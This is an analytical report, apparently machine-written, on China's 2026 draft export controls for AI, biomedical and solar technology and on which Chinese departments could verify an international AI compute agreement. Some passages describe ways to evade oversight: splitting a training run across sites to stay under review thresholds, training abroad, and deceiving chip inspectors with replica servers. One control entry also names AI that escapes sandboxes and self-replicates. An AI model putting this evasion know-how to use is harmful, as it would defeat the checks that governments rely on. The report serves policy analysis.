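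In July 2025 the ministries restricted exports of technologies for making phosphate-based battery cathodes, including lithium iron phosphate, which is used in many electric car batteries. They also removed from the control list traditional Chinese architecture and a technology for controlling the environment inside buildings. According to JETRO, MOFCOM said the removals would help share Chinese building technology with the world.

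ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reports that recent additions have mostly been rare earths, magnets and battery materials, which foreign industries depend on China to process. AI is a less obvious candidate, because American companies also make leading models.

### The 40 proposed entries

In Announcement No. 48 of 16 October 2026, MOFCOM and MOST proposed to prohibit exports of 14 technologies and restrict 26. The AI part has six prohibitions and 17 restrictions, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The table groups the AI entries by subject, based mainly on summaries by Akin and National Law Review. Most entries apply only above stated technical thresholds.

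| Subject | Proposed prohibition | Proposed restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on China's "core data" and used to provide services | Models trained on "important data" and used to provide services; core technology of models that meet one of three tests |
| AI agents | High-performance agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Technology for planning tasks, using tools, coordinating several agents and making strategic decisions |
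| Cybersecurity | AI that writes malicious code and alters it to avoid detection | AI that helps to discover software vulnerabilities |
| Detecting AI-made content | Systems for the security of China's cross-border network data, with at least 95 per cent accuracy and recall | Other systems with at least 98 per cent accuracy and recall |
| Hidden data, speech and language | None | Hiding information in images and video; voiceprint recognition; translation of Chinese and ethnic minority languages |
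| Chips | None | Some designs for AI chips and memory chips |
| Computing clusters | None | Technology for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI accelerator cards |

The prohibition on detection systems starts at a lower accuracy than the restriction because it covers only systems designed specifically or mainly for the security of data crossing China's borders. A more accurate detector for ordinary videos could still be exported with a licence.

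Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, lists several technical measures for the malicious code entry: success at writing and running malicious code, getting past defences, escaping from a sandbox (a closed environment for testing software) and self-replicating.

Two of the entries depend on a model's training data. **Core data** is information whose leak could do particularly serious harm to political security, the economy, social order or the public interest. **Important data** is a lower grade of sensitive information. The restriction on models trained on important data has two exceptions. The first applies if the developer took the necessary security measures and the important data made up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data, did not substantially improve research capability in the field concerned, and does not reappear in the model's output. The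 second applies if the important data was already lawfully public.

Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that a company could need a licence even if the data never left China. A hospital software firm might train a model in Beijing on restricted health records and send only the weights to a client in Thailand. The data export rules would cover any transfer of the records, and the catalogue would cover the weights.

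The other 17 entries concern biomedicine and solar power. A Chinese company could not sell a foreign buyer its proprietary platform for developing cell and gene therapies, but it could license the platform abroad or use it to serve foreign clients. The ministries also proposed to ban exports of techniques for making pathogens more dangerous.

The 12 solar entries cover the manufacture of polysilicon, wafers and cells, and include a ban on exporting technology for preparing silicon wafers 70 micrometres thick or less. They also cover some equipment that embodies the technology. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) says that it is unusual to put equipment in this catalogue and that the solar industry, unlike AI and biomedicine, has no easier route to a licence. MOFCOM says the controls do not apply to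 products made with listed technologies, except for that equipment.

### Three ways for a large model to qualify

The entry on large models restricts their core technology. That means the weights, important checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, architecture designs, and methods for training a model efficiently or running it faster. The technology is restricted if the model meets any one of these tests:

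- **Compute.** Training took at least 10²⁶ floating point operations (FLOP).
- **Size.** The model has at least two trillion parameters, the numbers it learns in training.
- **Ranking.** At the time of export, the model is in the global top ten on a public evaluation by a mainstream testing organisation or large industrial platform.

The Straits Times reported the important data condition and the size and ranking tests as parts of one rule. The law firms list them as separate entries. Under their reading, a two-trillion-parameter model would need a licence even if its developer had used no important data.

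#### Compute

The compute threshold matches the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and in SB 53, a Californian AI safety law. ChinaTalk reports, citing estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI, that no released Chinese model had reached the threshold by 20 October 2026. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the threshold.

Many Chinese developers use a design called a mixture of experts, which activates only part of the model for each piece of text. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for every active parameter and every token, a token being a word or part of a word. Suppose a hypothetical developer in Hangzhou trains a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active at a time, on 40 trillion tokens:

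6 × (95 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The model is well below the threshold and would need about 175 trillion tokens of training to reach it. If all 2.4 trillion parameters were active for every token, the same training text would take about 5.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly six times the threshold. The compute test therefore misses very large models that use only some of their parameters for each token, which Chinese companies have the most reason to build because they are short of advanced chips.

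#### Size

The Hangzhou model easily exceeds two trillion parameters. ChinaTalk, again using Epoch AI's figures, lists four Chinese models above that size: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.ai had models near or above one trillion, so their next releases might exceed two trillion. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with five to ten trillion parameters.

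Developers choose the number of parameters, so a company could stop at 1.9 trillion to avoid applying for a licence. The ranking test is a partial safeguard, because the model might still require a licence because of its ranking.

#### Ranking

The ranking test is the hardest to apply because the ministries have not said which rankings count, and evaluators often disagree. It covers overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency and other measures. A cheap model could qualify because many people use it, even if stronger models exist.

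A model's status could also change while the model itself stays the same. Suppose a company starts negotiating a licence in March for a model that ranks fourteenth. If two higher-ranked models drop out of the ranking and the company's model overtakes two others before the weights are delivered in May, it will be tenth and subject to control. The exporter would therefore have to check the rankings again just before delivery.

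Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, a system that helps AI models answer more users at lower cost. Colville thinks that DeepInfer might qualify under the draft because it speeds up DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, then the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. This assumes that officials would accept OpenRouter's usage figures as a ranking, which is plausible because state media cite them as a sign of Chinese models' popularity abroad.

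### Clusters and chip designs

Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together for weeks. The cluster entry covers the technology for connecting more than 10,000 accelerator cards, keeping the cluster running when some cards fail, dividing work among them and combining different types of chip. These methods matter to a country that cannot freely buy the best chips, because good coordination can partly make up for weaker ones.

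Under the draft, a Chinese cloud company that built its own data centre in Malaysia and used this technology there could get an automatic licence. A company selling the same software to a Malaysian telecoms operator would have to apply in the ordinary way, unless the software fell below the thresholds.

The chip entries cover designs for new architectures and instruction sets, according to Colville. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) mentions 2.5-dimensional and 3-dimensional AI chips and 3-dimensional flash memory. These place components side by side on a shared base or stack them, which saves space and moves data faster. Chinese designers who have chips made in foreign factories must send the design files abroad, which is a technology export, so the ministries proposed automatic licences for these transfers too.

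### Published technology and automatic licences

MOFCOM and MOST proposed to exclude AI technology that is already public, for example through an open-source release or an academic paper. National Law Review warns that this exclusion does not cover the first release. The weights of a restricted model are not public until the developer publishes them, so publishing them is an export that needs permission.

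For that case the ministries proposed an automatic licence, which MOFCOM describes as allowing export almost as soon as the company files. Automatic licences and similar measures would also cover joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards. They would not cover anything on the prohibited list, so a developer could not publish the weights of a model trained on core data under this arrangement. MOFCOM also promised further help for exports needed for joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China promotes.

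Colville points out that China has no established procedure for automatic licences in technology trade. Since 2004 it has used them for imports of goods it wants to monitor, and they usually take ten working days. If technology licences took as long, developers would wait two weeks to publish a model, which would be inconvenient in an industry where competitors release models within days of each other, but not a serious obstacle. The larger uncertainty is whether MOFCOM could delay an application it did not like. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies not to treat the proposed arrangements as exemptions that already apply.

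The exclusion gives developers a reason to publish early, because a later restriction does not cover weights that are already public. ChinaTalk expects some companies to rush to release models that exceed the thresholds before the rules become final, and wonders whether DeepSeek asked officials before releasing DeepInfer. If a developer publishes a model's weights but keeps its training code and earlier checkpoints private, those would stay under control if the model met one of the tests.

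### The registration duty already in force

The prohibitions and licences are only proposals, but MOFCOM and MOST introduced a registration duty for all 40 technologies at the same time. It took effect on 16 October 2026 and lasts until the revised catalogue does. An exporter must register on MOFCOM's online platform before any of these events:

1. It transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad, for example by selling a patent.
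2. It licenses technology in China for use abroad.
3. The owner or actual controller of technology in China changes to a foreign party.
4. Another event occurs for which MOFCOM has expressly required registration.

The exporter identifies itself and the recipient, and states the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected value, according to 經濟通's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). The form also has a question on secrecy grade, according to ChinaTalk. Exporters have to judge for themselves whether the duty applies.

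The duty covers exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October. A Shenzhen company that had agreed in August to send a partner a listed chip design in three stages, and had sent only the first by that date, would have to register before sending the rest.

Registration only requires a filing, so the company does not have to wait for a decision unless another rule requires one. ChinaTalk found no registration duty in earlier revisions of the catalogue and thinks officials want better data before deciding what to license. The filings could also give MOFCOM early warning of a sale it wants to stop, in time to seek the State Council's approval for a temporary restriction under Article 20 of the Foreign Trade Law.

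The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) still described the entries as proposed on 17 November, as did Akin on 20 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's 3 December article also treats them as a proposal, although its wording suggests the firm wrote it before comments closed. A delay would be normal, since the ministries consulted on the battery entries in January 2025 and adopted them that July.

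### One model exported four ways

The Hangzhou developer's model meets the size test, and its training involved no core or important data. The rules that apply to it depend on how the developer takes it abroad.

| Form of export | Registration now | If the ministries adopt the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign customers use the model through an API, with servers in China | Probably not | No licence |
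| A foreign bank licenses the weights and runs them on its own servers | Yes | Ordinary licence |
| The developer publishes the weights for anyone to download | Unclear | Automatic licence for the first release |
| A foreign company buys the developer | Yes | Probably an ordinary licence, alongside any investment review |

**API service.** An API lets a customer's software send questions to the model over the internet and receive answers, without the customer ever holding the weights. MOFCOM says that such access falls outside the proposed controls on large models, as do apps, websites and online software based on a restricted model. API access also does not clearly fit any of the four registration events, although MOFCOM's explanation covered the future catalogue, not the interim duty.

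A developer that copies the weights to a data centre in Frankfurt to give European customers faster replies would need a licence, because the weights would leave China even though the customers still use an API. The licence could be automatic if the developer ran its own cloud there, but using another company's cloud would probably require an ordinary application. Z.ai, for instance, sells access to its models through Amazon's cloud, according to The Straits Times. The exclusion for public technology would cover any of those models whose weights were already published.

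A bank in Singapore might want its own copy of a Chinese AI model so that customer data never leaves its servers. Jincheng Tongda & Neal gives the licensing of model weights as an example of what exporters must already register. Under the draft, the developer would also need a licence and, if the existing procedure applied, a letter of intent before substantive negotiations. National Law Review suggests that foreign customers may find a hosted service safer than a contract that depends on the delivery of weights.

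MOFCOM excludes "lightweight" deployment on users' devices but has not defined the term. A small version of the model on the bank's laptops would probably qualify, and the full model on its servers would not. If the developer sends the bank improved weights every three months, each delivery might be a new export. According to the Mondaq article, practitioners disagree about this for the AI in industrial machines, which manufacturers update over the internet after delivery.

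An open release of model weights has no buyer, contract or known end user. It resembles licensing technology abroad, since people in other countries receive permission to use the weights. The registration form has a space for exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases and to code shared within a corporate group. A cautious developer would register. If the ministries adopted the draft, the developer would apply for an automatic licence before the first release, and the published weights would then be outside the controls.

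If a company is sold to a foreign buyer, the buyer gains control of its model weights, even if they stay on the same servers in Hangzhou. Registration covers this change of control. It does not cover a minority investment that leaves control where it was, according to a National Law Review guide. The guide adds that the ministries have not defined "actual controller" in the announcement, or explained how it applies to companies that foreign investors control through contracts instead of shares. Many Chinese technology firms have such structures.

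### Meta's purchase of Manus

A sale of this kind had been reversed before the ministries wrote the new rules. In December 2025 the American company Meta agreed to buy Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents and had moved from China to Singapore. MOFCOM reviewed the deal. A security review under the NDRC, the planning ministry, then led the parties to undo it, according to ChinaTalk.

In such a sale, MOFCOM controls whether technology may go to a foreign party, and the NDRC leads the review of whether the foreign investment threatens national security. The NDRC's review ended the Manus deal. ChinaTalk reads the third registration event as turning the Manus case into a general rule, so that MOFCOM could in future require an export licence for a similar sale even if the company had first moved to Singapore.

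That reading goes a little beyond the announcement, which concerns technology "in China". If a start-up has moved all of its technology to Singapore, a later sale there may not be covered. But the move itself would usually involve transferring or licensing technology to a foreign entity, which the developer would have to register. Under the finished catalogue, the developer could need a licence for the move if its agents met the technical thresholds. MOFCOM would therefore learn of the problem earlier than from news of an acquisition.

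Export licensing and investment review could also produce different results for the same deal. Officials might accept a foreign owner but forbid the transfer of the model weights. The buyer would then get an office and some staff, but little of what it had paid for.

### Why China wants these controls

MOFCOM says a main reason for the AI entries is to prevent misuse. Its spokesperson said that AI that generates malicious code could be used to attack infrastructure, defence industries and government systems, and that non-state groups might obtain it. This explains the cybersecurity entries well but the large-model entry less well, because foreigners could still use a restricted model through an API and its developer could publish the weights with an automatic licence. The draft is stricter about licensing a model to a Singaporean bank than about releasing it openly. A government worried mainly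 about terrorists or criminals would do the reverse, because published weights cannot be recalled.

Another explanation is that China wants to protect valuable know-how. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told Global Times that updating the catalogue stops foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced technologies. *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a commentary on the Hong Kong news site HK01, describes how Chinese solar companies once helped create their own competitors by exporting production lines. This explanation fits the API exemption, since customers can pay for answers without learning how the model works, and the biomedical entries, which prohibit selling a platform but allow licensing it.

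Chinese companies that publish their models' weights give them to competitors for free, but ChinaTalk notes that these companies usually keep their training data and training code private. The draft would let them keep publishing weights, but would control the private data and code. The government has also made open-source AI part of its strategy for gaining users abroad.

The third explanation is bargaining power. The HK01 commentary welcomes the controls as a response to American limits on chips and compares them to cards China can now play. Colville, who is more critical, thinks the immediate aim is monitoring but that the ministries have given themselves a way to delay or block releases later. MOFCOM denies that the revision targets any country, and Global Times says talk of barriers misreads a routine exercise. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura told The Straits Times that the revision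 was "more than routine maintenance".

China would have less leverage with AI models than it has with rare earths, at least for now. A factory that runs out of yttrium has to find more, but a company that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep using it, and American models are available as substitutes. China's leverage would grow if its developers took the lead in some field and stopped publishing their weights. The first applications for automatic licences should give better evidence of the ministries' intentions, particularly if a leading developer wants to publish a model during a trade dispute.

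## Who could administer obligations on computing power and AI models

The proposed additions to the technology catalogue would apply when an AI model, or the technology behind it, leaves China. An international agreement on AI could also limit what companies do on their own computers inside China, and no Chinese department is clearly responsible for enforcing such limits now. No such agreement exists, and China and the United States have so far agreed only to keep talking. Several groups of researchers have worked out what states would have to do under one. They don't discuss individual ministries, so the matches with Chinese departments in this section are inferences from the powers those departments hold today.

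### Seven duties that an agreement might contain

In a RAND working paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose that states check whether declared uses of large-scale compute (thousands of AI chips running for several months) follow the rules, and whether anyone is using large-scale compute without declaring it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) give three example goals: locating AI compute, ruling out very large training runs, and confirming that a test of a model is genuine. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want governments to be able to halt dangerous training altogether, and also propose a chip registry, checks on buyers and limits on chip production.

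Put together, these proposals imply seven duties:

1. **Declare large computing clusters.** The state lists the data centres that hold many AI chips, and other states look for omissions.
2. **Track or license chips.** A registry records who holds the chips and where, from the factory onwards.
3. **Report large training runs.** A developer declares any run above a threshold and accounts for the rest of its chips' time.
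4. **Test models before release.** Evaluators measure, for example, how much a model would help someone to make a weapon of mass destruction.
5. **Control the transfer of weights.** The weights stay in a secure data centre or leave it only with permission.
6. **Receive foreign inspectors.** Visitors count chips, check serial numbers and perhaps install cameras.
7. **Cover military systems.** Baker and colleagues include military limits among the rules that their methods could support.

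The first two overlap. Scher and Thiergart would track the chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies make the chips and developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites.

Most of the technical methods are not ready. Baker and colleagues describe devices that would monitor traffic between chips, and security features inside the chips, but they expect cheats to be able to get around both until much more research is done. Physical inspections, staff interviews and whistleblower programmes need little new technology. So in its first years a Chinese authority would mainly need officials who can enter buildings and demand records, and chip engineers would become more important later.

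### What MIIT, the NDRC and the CAC control at home

#### The NDRC and the building

An investor in a new data centre usually deals with the local planning or industry office first. In most provinces the investor only has to file the project there and does not need the office's approval, according to Mondaq's *算力中心的MaaS服务合规进阶*, a legal overview from September 2026. The energy review is harder. Under a 2023 NDRC order that the overview cites, the provincial authority reviews any project that will use the equivalent of 10,000 tonnes of coal or more a year, and construction cannot start until the authority agrees.

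Reviewers look closely at how much of a data centre's electricity reaches the computers. National policy calls for large new data centres to draw less than 1.3 units of power for each unit that the computing equipment uses, and less than 1.25 at the national computing hubs. Beijing's planners have also told some projects to get at least 60 per cent of their power from renewables in 2026 and all of it by 2030. The state can therefore attach detailed conditions to a cluster before it is built, though the conditions Mondaq describes cover only power and heat, not what the computers will calculate.

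The NDRC also oversees the National Data Administration, which published draft rules on data for AI in November 2026. 經濟通 reported that the draft covers the use of data in training and would require AI companies to guard against illegal output, with lighter liability for firms that take reasonable precautions. Because the rules concern training data and output, they would be of little help in measuring compute.

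#### MIIT and the sale of computing services

MIIT's main power over data centres is telecoms licensing. A company that rents out racks, servers, computing power or cloud services needs a licence, from MIIT if it operates in several provinces and from the provincial communications administration otherwise. A company that computes only for itself does not, in principle, need one. Some centres have sold capacity as a "test" or "pilot" while waiting for a licence, and Mondaq warns that this can lead to confiscated income, fines or closure.

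MIIT tightened its supervision of those sales on 4 December 2026 with a notice on billing for cloud services, computing power and tokens. According to Xinhua, companies must set rules for how they generate, store and display billing data, and provincial communications administrations will use platform monitoring, technical spot checks and company reports to find inaccurate bills. MIIT also wants to explore a common billing unit. The notice protects customers and does not mention training, but a reliable record of who bought how much computing time is close to what a verifier would need. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes auditing the capacity that cloud companies provide to each customer to check how buyers use American chips.

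MIIT promotes the same industry. Its June 2026 guidelines set 17 tasks for combining AI with telecoms and emphasize computing power, according to Global Times' *China’s top industry regulator issues guidelines to chart AI and digital infrastructure* (2026). Yicai Global's *China’s MIIT to Form AI Application Service Ecosystem* reports that in late August the ministry said it wanted 2,000 AI service providers by year-end.

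#### The CAC and the public

The powers of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) begin when the Chinese public can use a model. Providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must file them with the CAC. By 31 October 2026 it had accepted filings for 1,245 services, 133 of them in the previous two months, according to its *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications use a model filed by someone else, and their operators only register with the local cyberspace office.

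According to a CAC notice, a single online system has handled filings for generative AI, recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and blockchain services since 9 November, replacing two older systems. This makes it easier for the CAC to see when one company runs several kinds of service. The CAC also has influence over data. Under a State Council regulation in force since January 2025, companies that handle important data must send the authorities a risk assessment every year, which could help officials apply the important data test in the draft catalogue.

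### One training run of 10²⁶ operations

The Hangzhou developer from the previous section could build a cluster of 50,000 AI chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips rarely reach their rated speed in training, so we assume they run at 40 per cent of it.

50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

10²⁶ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁹) = 5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 58 days

The total matches the compute test in the draft catalogue, and Colville compares it to what OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra. If the run began on 1 March 2027, it would finish on 27 April.

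The cluster would be hard to hide from energy officials. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the site needs 70 megawatts, or about 613 million kilowatt-hours a year. At the standard Chinese conversion of 0.1229 kilograms of coal per kilowatt-hour, that is about 75,000 tonnes, more than seven times the level that triggers a provincial review.

| Stage | Who would learn of it | What they would know |
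|---|---|---|
| The developer plans the site | Local planning or industry office | Investor, location and purpose |
| Before construction | Provincial energy reviewers | Expected power use and efficiency |
| The chips arrive | Customs, for declared imports | Type and number of imported chips |
| The cluster opens | MIIT or the provincial communications administration, only if the developer sells capacity | The operator and its services |
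| 1 March to 27 April: the run | Nobody has to be told | Power use might reveal heavy activity |
| A foreign buyer licenses the weights | MOFCOM, before the transfer | Recipient, purpose and expected value |
| The developer offers the model to the Chinese public | Local cyberspace office, then the CAC | The model and the service |

Officials could thus know about the building long before the run and about the model soon afterwards, but no notice would be required during the 58 days in between. If the developer kept the model for its own research, MOFCOM and the CAC might never learn of it. The rows on chips and power use are inferences. Chips made in China do not pass through Customs, and none of the rules described here requires buyers to report them to a central register.

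Who would know about the training run depends on how the developer arranges the chips. If it rented the 50,000 chips from a cloud company, the bills would show a single customer using them for two months, and MIIT's new checks would at least reach the company that holds those records. If it spread the run over ten sites with 5,000 chips each, every site would use about 7,500 tonnes of coal equivalent and stay below the threshold for provincial review, and ten local offices might each know about one ordinary data centre. Scher and Thiergart mention groups of about 5,000 chips when they warn that a country could train a large model covertly on scattered machines.

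The developer could also train the model abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that data centres in other countries supply a fifth of China's AI compute and a third of its compute suitable for the most advanced training. A training run in Malaysia would not need a Chinese energy review or telecoms licence. If the finished weights never entered China, they might not count as technology leaving it either. Since 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department has required a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that rent Chinese companies more than roughly 760 Nvidia H100s' worth of compute. ChinaTalk doubts that the department will enforce the rule. If it does, more Chinese training runs will probably take place at home, within reach of Chinese regulators.

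Suppose a threshold agreement existed and the developer denied having made the run. A verifier could use what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The cluster offers 438 million chip-hours a year (50,000 chips for 8,760 hours), and the run needs about 69 million. If the developer shows that 390 million went to other work, the remaining 48 million seem too few for the run. But the run would need only 35 million if engineers raised the chips' use to 80 per cent of their rating. The verifier therefore has to estimate the highest efficiency the run could have reached, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem.

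### How the candidates compare

The table compares nine candidates on the four things any of them would need. "None known" means no published rule or account describes one.

| Body | Legal power today | Data it holds | Technical staff | Experience with foreign inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOFCOM | Exports, including the registration of listed AI technology | Exporters, recipients and technologies | Licensing officials and outside experts | None known as host |
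| MIIT | Data centres that sell services; controlled chemicals | Telecoms licences and billing checks | Its own research institutes | Long, through chemical weapons inspections |
| NDRC | Energy review; security review of foreign investment | Planned sites and their power use | Planners and energy reviewers | None known |
| CAC | Public AI services and some data transfers | Filed models and services | Officials who review filings | None known |
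| MOST | The technology catalogue, with MOFCOM | Provincial reviews of technology exports | Officials who know research | None known |
| CAEA | Nuclear materials and exports | Accounts of nuclear material | Nuclear specialists | Long, with the IAEA |
| MFA | Treaty talks, but no licensing | Other departments' reports | Diplomats | Deals with treaty bodies abroad |
| CMC bodies | The armed forces | Military systems | Military engineers | Not published |
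| New office | None until somebody grants it | None | None | None |

On paper MIIT does best, because it is the only candidate with some standing in all four columns. The NDRC's energy reviews would reveal a large cluster earlier than anything MIIT or the CAC holds, but its reviewers have no continuing reason to enter a data centre once it is running. MOST understands the research but seems to leave much of the work on its own catalogue to MOFCOM.

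CAEA's nuclear accounting work is similar to keeping track of chips. In both, an operator declares what it holds and inspectors look for anything missing. Chips are easier to count than uranium in a pipe, but counting them doesn't show how they have been used. CAEA has no authority over data centres, so it would be more useful as a source of trained people and written procedures than as the lead department.

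No candidate has much to offer on whistleblowers. MOFCOM rewards members of the public who report export violations, but those reports go to the Chinese government. A foreign state worried about a project that the government had approved would need the project's staff to be able to speak to outsiders. Baker and colleagues treat protecting whistleblowers from their own state as a separate design problem.

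### The case for MOFCOM

The argument for MOFCOM has four premises:

1. It already licenses sensitive technology, and it can inspect companies and fine them.
2. AI has entered its system, since exporters have had to register listed AI technology since October 2026.
3. It does not need many engineers, because it can consult other departments and outside experts.
4. An agreement would mainly concern technology that crosses the border.

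The first is true, and the second is partly true because the licences are still only proposed. The third holds for deciding a single application, where an expert only has to read the file. But to monitor a computing cluster for two months, MOFCOM would depend on staff from outside the ministry throughout.

The fourth premise is the weak one. Among the seven duties, MOFCOM's powers cover the transfer of weights abroad and the export of chips, but they do not clearly cover declaring clusters, reporting training runs or testing models. The catalogue applies only when technology leaves China, so it does not cover a training run in Hangzhou.

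MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026) lists the "export situations" in which companies must register, and the list ends with a clause that lets MOFCOM name others. MOFCOM could probably use this clause to cover an unusual way of sending model weights abroad. The announcement rests on the Foreign Trade Law and a regulation on technology trade, and using the clause to make a company report training in China would go beyond the purpose of both. The State Council or the legislature would have to act first.

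Another difficulty is MOFCOM's habit of tying licences to trade disputes, which might leave a foreign government wondering whether a late inspection was a technical problem or a bargaining move. The US Bureau of Industry and Security has the same double role, which weakens the objection. Avellar and Grunewald design their checks around the bureau, which enforces export controls on China, and argue that methods tested there could later support an international agreement. They also warn that the bureau is short of money and recommend using accredited private auditors. MOFCOM might face a similar shortage if China gave it the work, since its enforcement team already covers every dual-use export in the country.

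### The case for MIIT

The first argument for MIIT is its experience with chemical weapons controls. An agreement that limits compute would need declarations from companies and regular access to their sites, and MIIT has organised both for chemical plants since 2008.

That experience would apply to many of the steps Avellar and Grunewald set out for inspecting a data centre abroad. The company first sends its inventory, a map of the racks and the names of the staff who will accompany the visitors. Inspectors then compare a random sample of serial numbers with the records and collect photographs. Much of this is paperwork and escorting, which the chemical weapons office already does.

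The same paper describes how such a visit can go wrong. American prosecutors have charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly deceived inspectors with non-working replica servers bearing copied serial-number stickers, and one of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. A host government would therefore have to check its own companies before foreign inspectors arrived, or be held responsible for a fraud it did not commit.

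There are two main objections to giving MIIT the lead. First, its telecoms licence does not cover the developer in the worked example, which owns its cluster and sells no capacity. The State Council could close that gap by requiring every cluster above a certain size to register, whoever uses it. This would be a modest change, because operators already file their projects with local offices and larger projects already go through energy review. Second, MIIT wants the AI industry to grow. But it has the same interest in the chemical industry, and China has received more chemical inspections than any other country. A ministry that promotes an industry can evidently also open it to inspectors, at least when a treaty leaves little choice.

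MIIT's technical capacity is harder to judge. Its research institutes include the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which Colville describes as a key state-backed think tank. The academy publishes on AI and telecoms, and its staff could probably count chips and read network diagrams, but some of the proposed methods require more than that. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for example, restricting the connections between groups of perhaps 128 chips, so that each group can answer users' questions but cannot efficiently join in a large training run. Inspectors would have to examine the cabling and make sure that nobody changed it later. Chemists cannot do this work, and it is unclear how many people at MIIT could.

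### The case for the CAC

The CAC would be the natural choice if an agreement began with testing. It is the only candidate that already reviews finished models before they reach users, and developers are used to applying to it. Adding a test for dangerous abilities to the existing filing would not require a separate application process or new applicants.

The filing covers public services that could sway opinion, so a model that a company uses only inside its own laboratory need not appear in it. The filing also comes after training. In the Hangzhou example, the CAC would first see the model after 27 April, when the weights already existed and could be stolen. An agreement to prevent certain training runs therefore could not rely on the filing, although an agreement on releases might.

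Testing also requires expertise beyond that needed to check a chatbot for forbidden content. Specialists in biology or cybersecurity would have to find out whether a model can, for example, plan an attack on a power grid. Foreign governments would also want proof that the Chinese evaluators had tested the model the company actually released. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test inside a protected area of a chip that executes only code both sides have approved, so that neither side learns the other's secrets. They doubt that present chips are secure enough to resist a determined state.

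The CAC differs from the ministries in that its website carries two names, the state's Cyberspace Administration and the office of the Party's central commission for cybersecurity. That could give its requests more weight with other departments, but it might also make foreign partners more wary of it as a neutral evaluator. Both points are inferences, and nothing published shows the CAC seeking the role.

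### Military systems

No civilian candidate could cover military systems on its own. The bodies that handle telecoms licences, energy reviews and model filings answer to the State Council or the Party's civilian side, while military clusters belong to the CMC. Any commitment about a military cluster would need the CMC's agreement and its personnel to control access to the site.

Chemical weapons inspections offer a partial precedent. By the end of 2024, 193 of the inspections in China had taken place outside civilian industrial plants. The locations presumably included military facilities for protection against chemical weapons and sites with chemical weapons abandoned by Japan. China has therefore probably let foreign inspectors into some military premises, under a treaty that closely defines what they may look at.

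AI would be harder, because a chemical defence laboratory has a narrow purpose, while the armed forces could use one cluster for weather forecasts, logistics and weapons design, and would have good reason to hide which. Negotiators might settle for a declaration that military clusters stay below a certain size, or exempt them altogether, but an exemption would let a developer avoid the rules by training its largest model at a military site. Baker and colleagues propose methods that would keep the models, data and code confidential and show inspectors only whether a rule had been met. These methods require devices that both sides trust, and nobody has yet built such devices for this purpose.

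### A new coordinating body

Since no department covers all seven duties, China could create an office above the existing departments. Foreign governments would then have a single point of contact, and the ministries would have a place to settle their disagreements. The table below shows how the work might be divided under such an office. This division is inferred from the comparisons above, and no Chinese official has proposed it.

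| Duty | Likely lead | Main help | What is missing today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare clusters | MIIT | NDRC | A duty on companies that compute only for themselves |
| Track chips | MIIT at home; MOFCOM for exports | Customs | A register of domestic sales |
| Report training runs | MIIT | MOST | A duty to notify anyone before training |
| Test models | CAC | MIIT's institutes, outside specialists | Power over models that the public cannot use |
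| Control weights | MOFCOM | MOST | A final catalogue, and security rules for weights kept in China |
| Receive inspectors | MIIT | MFA, with advice from CAEA | An agreement that defines access |
| Military systems | CMC | MFA | Any published arrangement |

MIIT's share is large, so a separate agency may not be worth having. The chemical weapons arrangement does without one, relying on MIIT's national office and an inter-ministerial meeting. That model would probably cost the least for AI as well, and it would avoid the long wait for a new agency to acquire data and staff. A new agency would make more sense if the agreement capped training, because the regulator would then have to refuse permission to China's most prominent companies. That might be awkward for a ministry that had just set a target for more AI firms.

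The law behind the existing export control coordination mechanism covers departments of both the State Council and the CMC, which gives the mechanism an advantage over an ordinary committee of ministries. The mechanism deals only with export control, but if China wanted a body that could deal with civilian and military computing clusters together, drafters could include the same departments in a new law.

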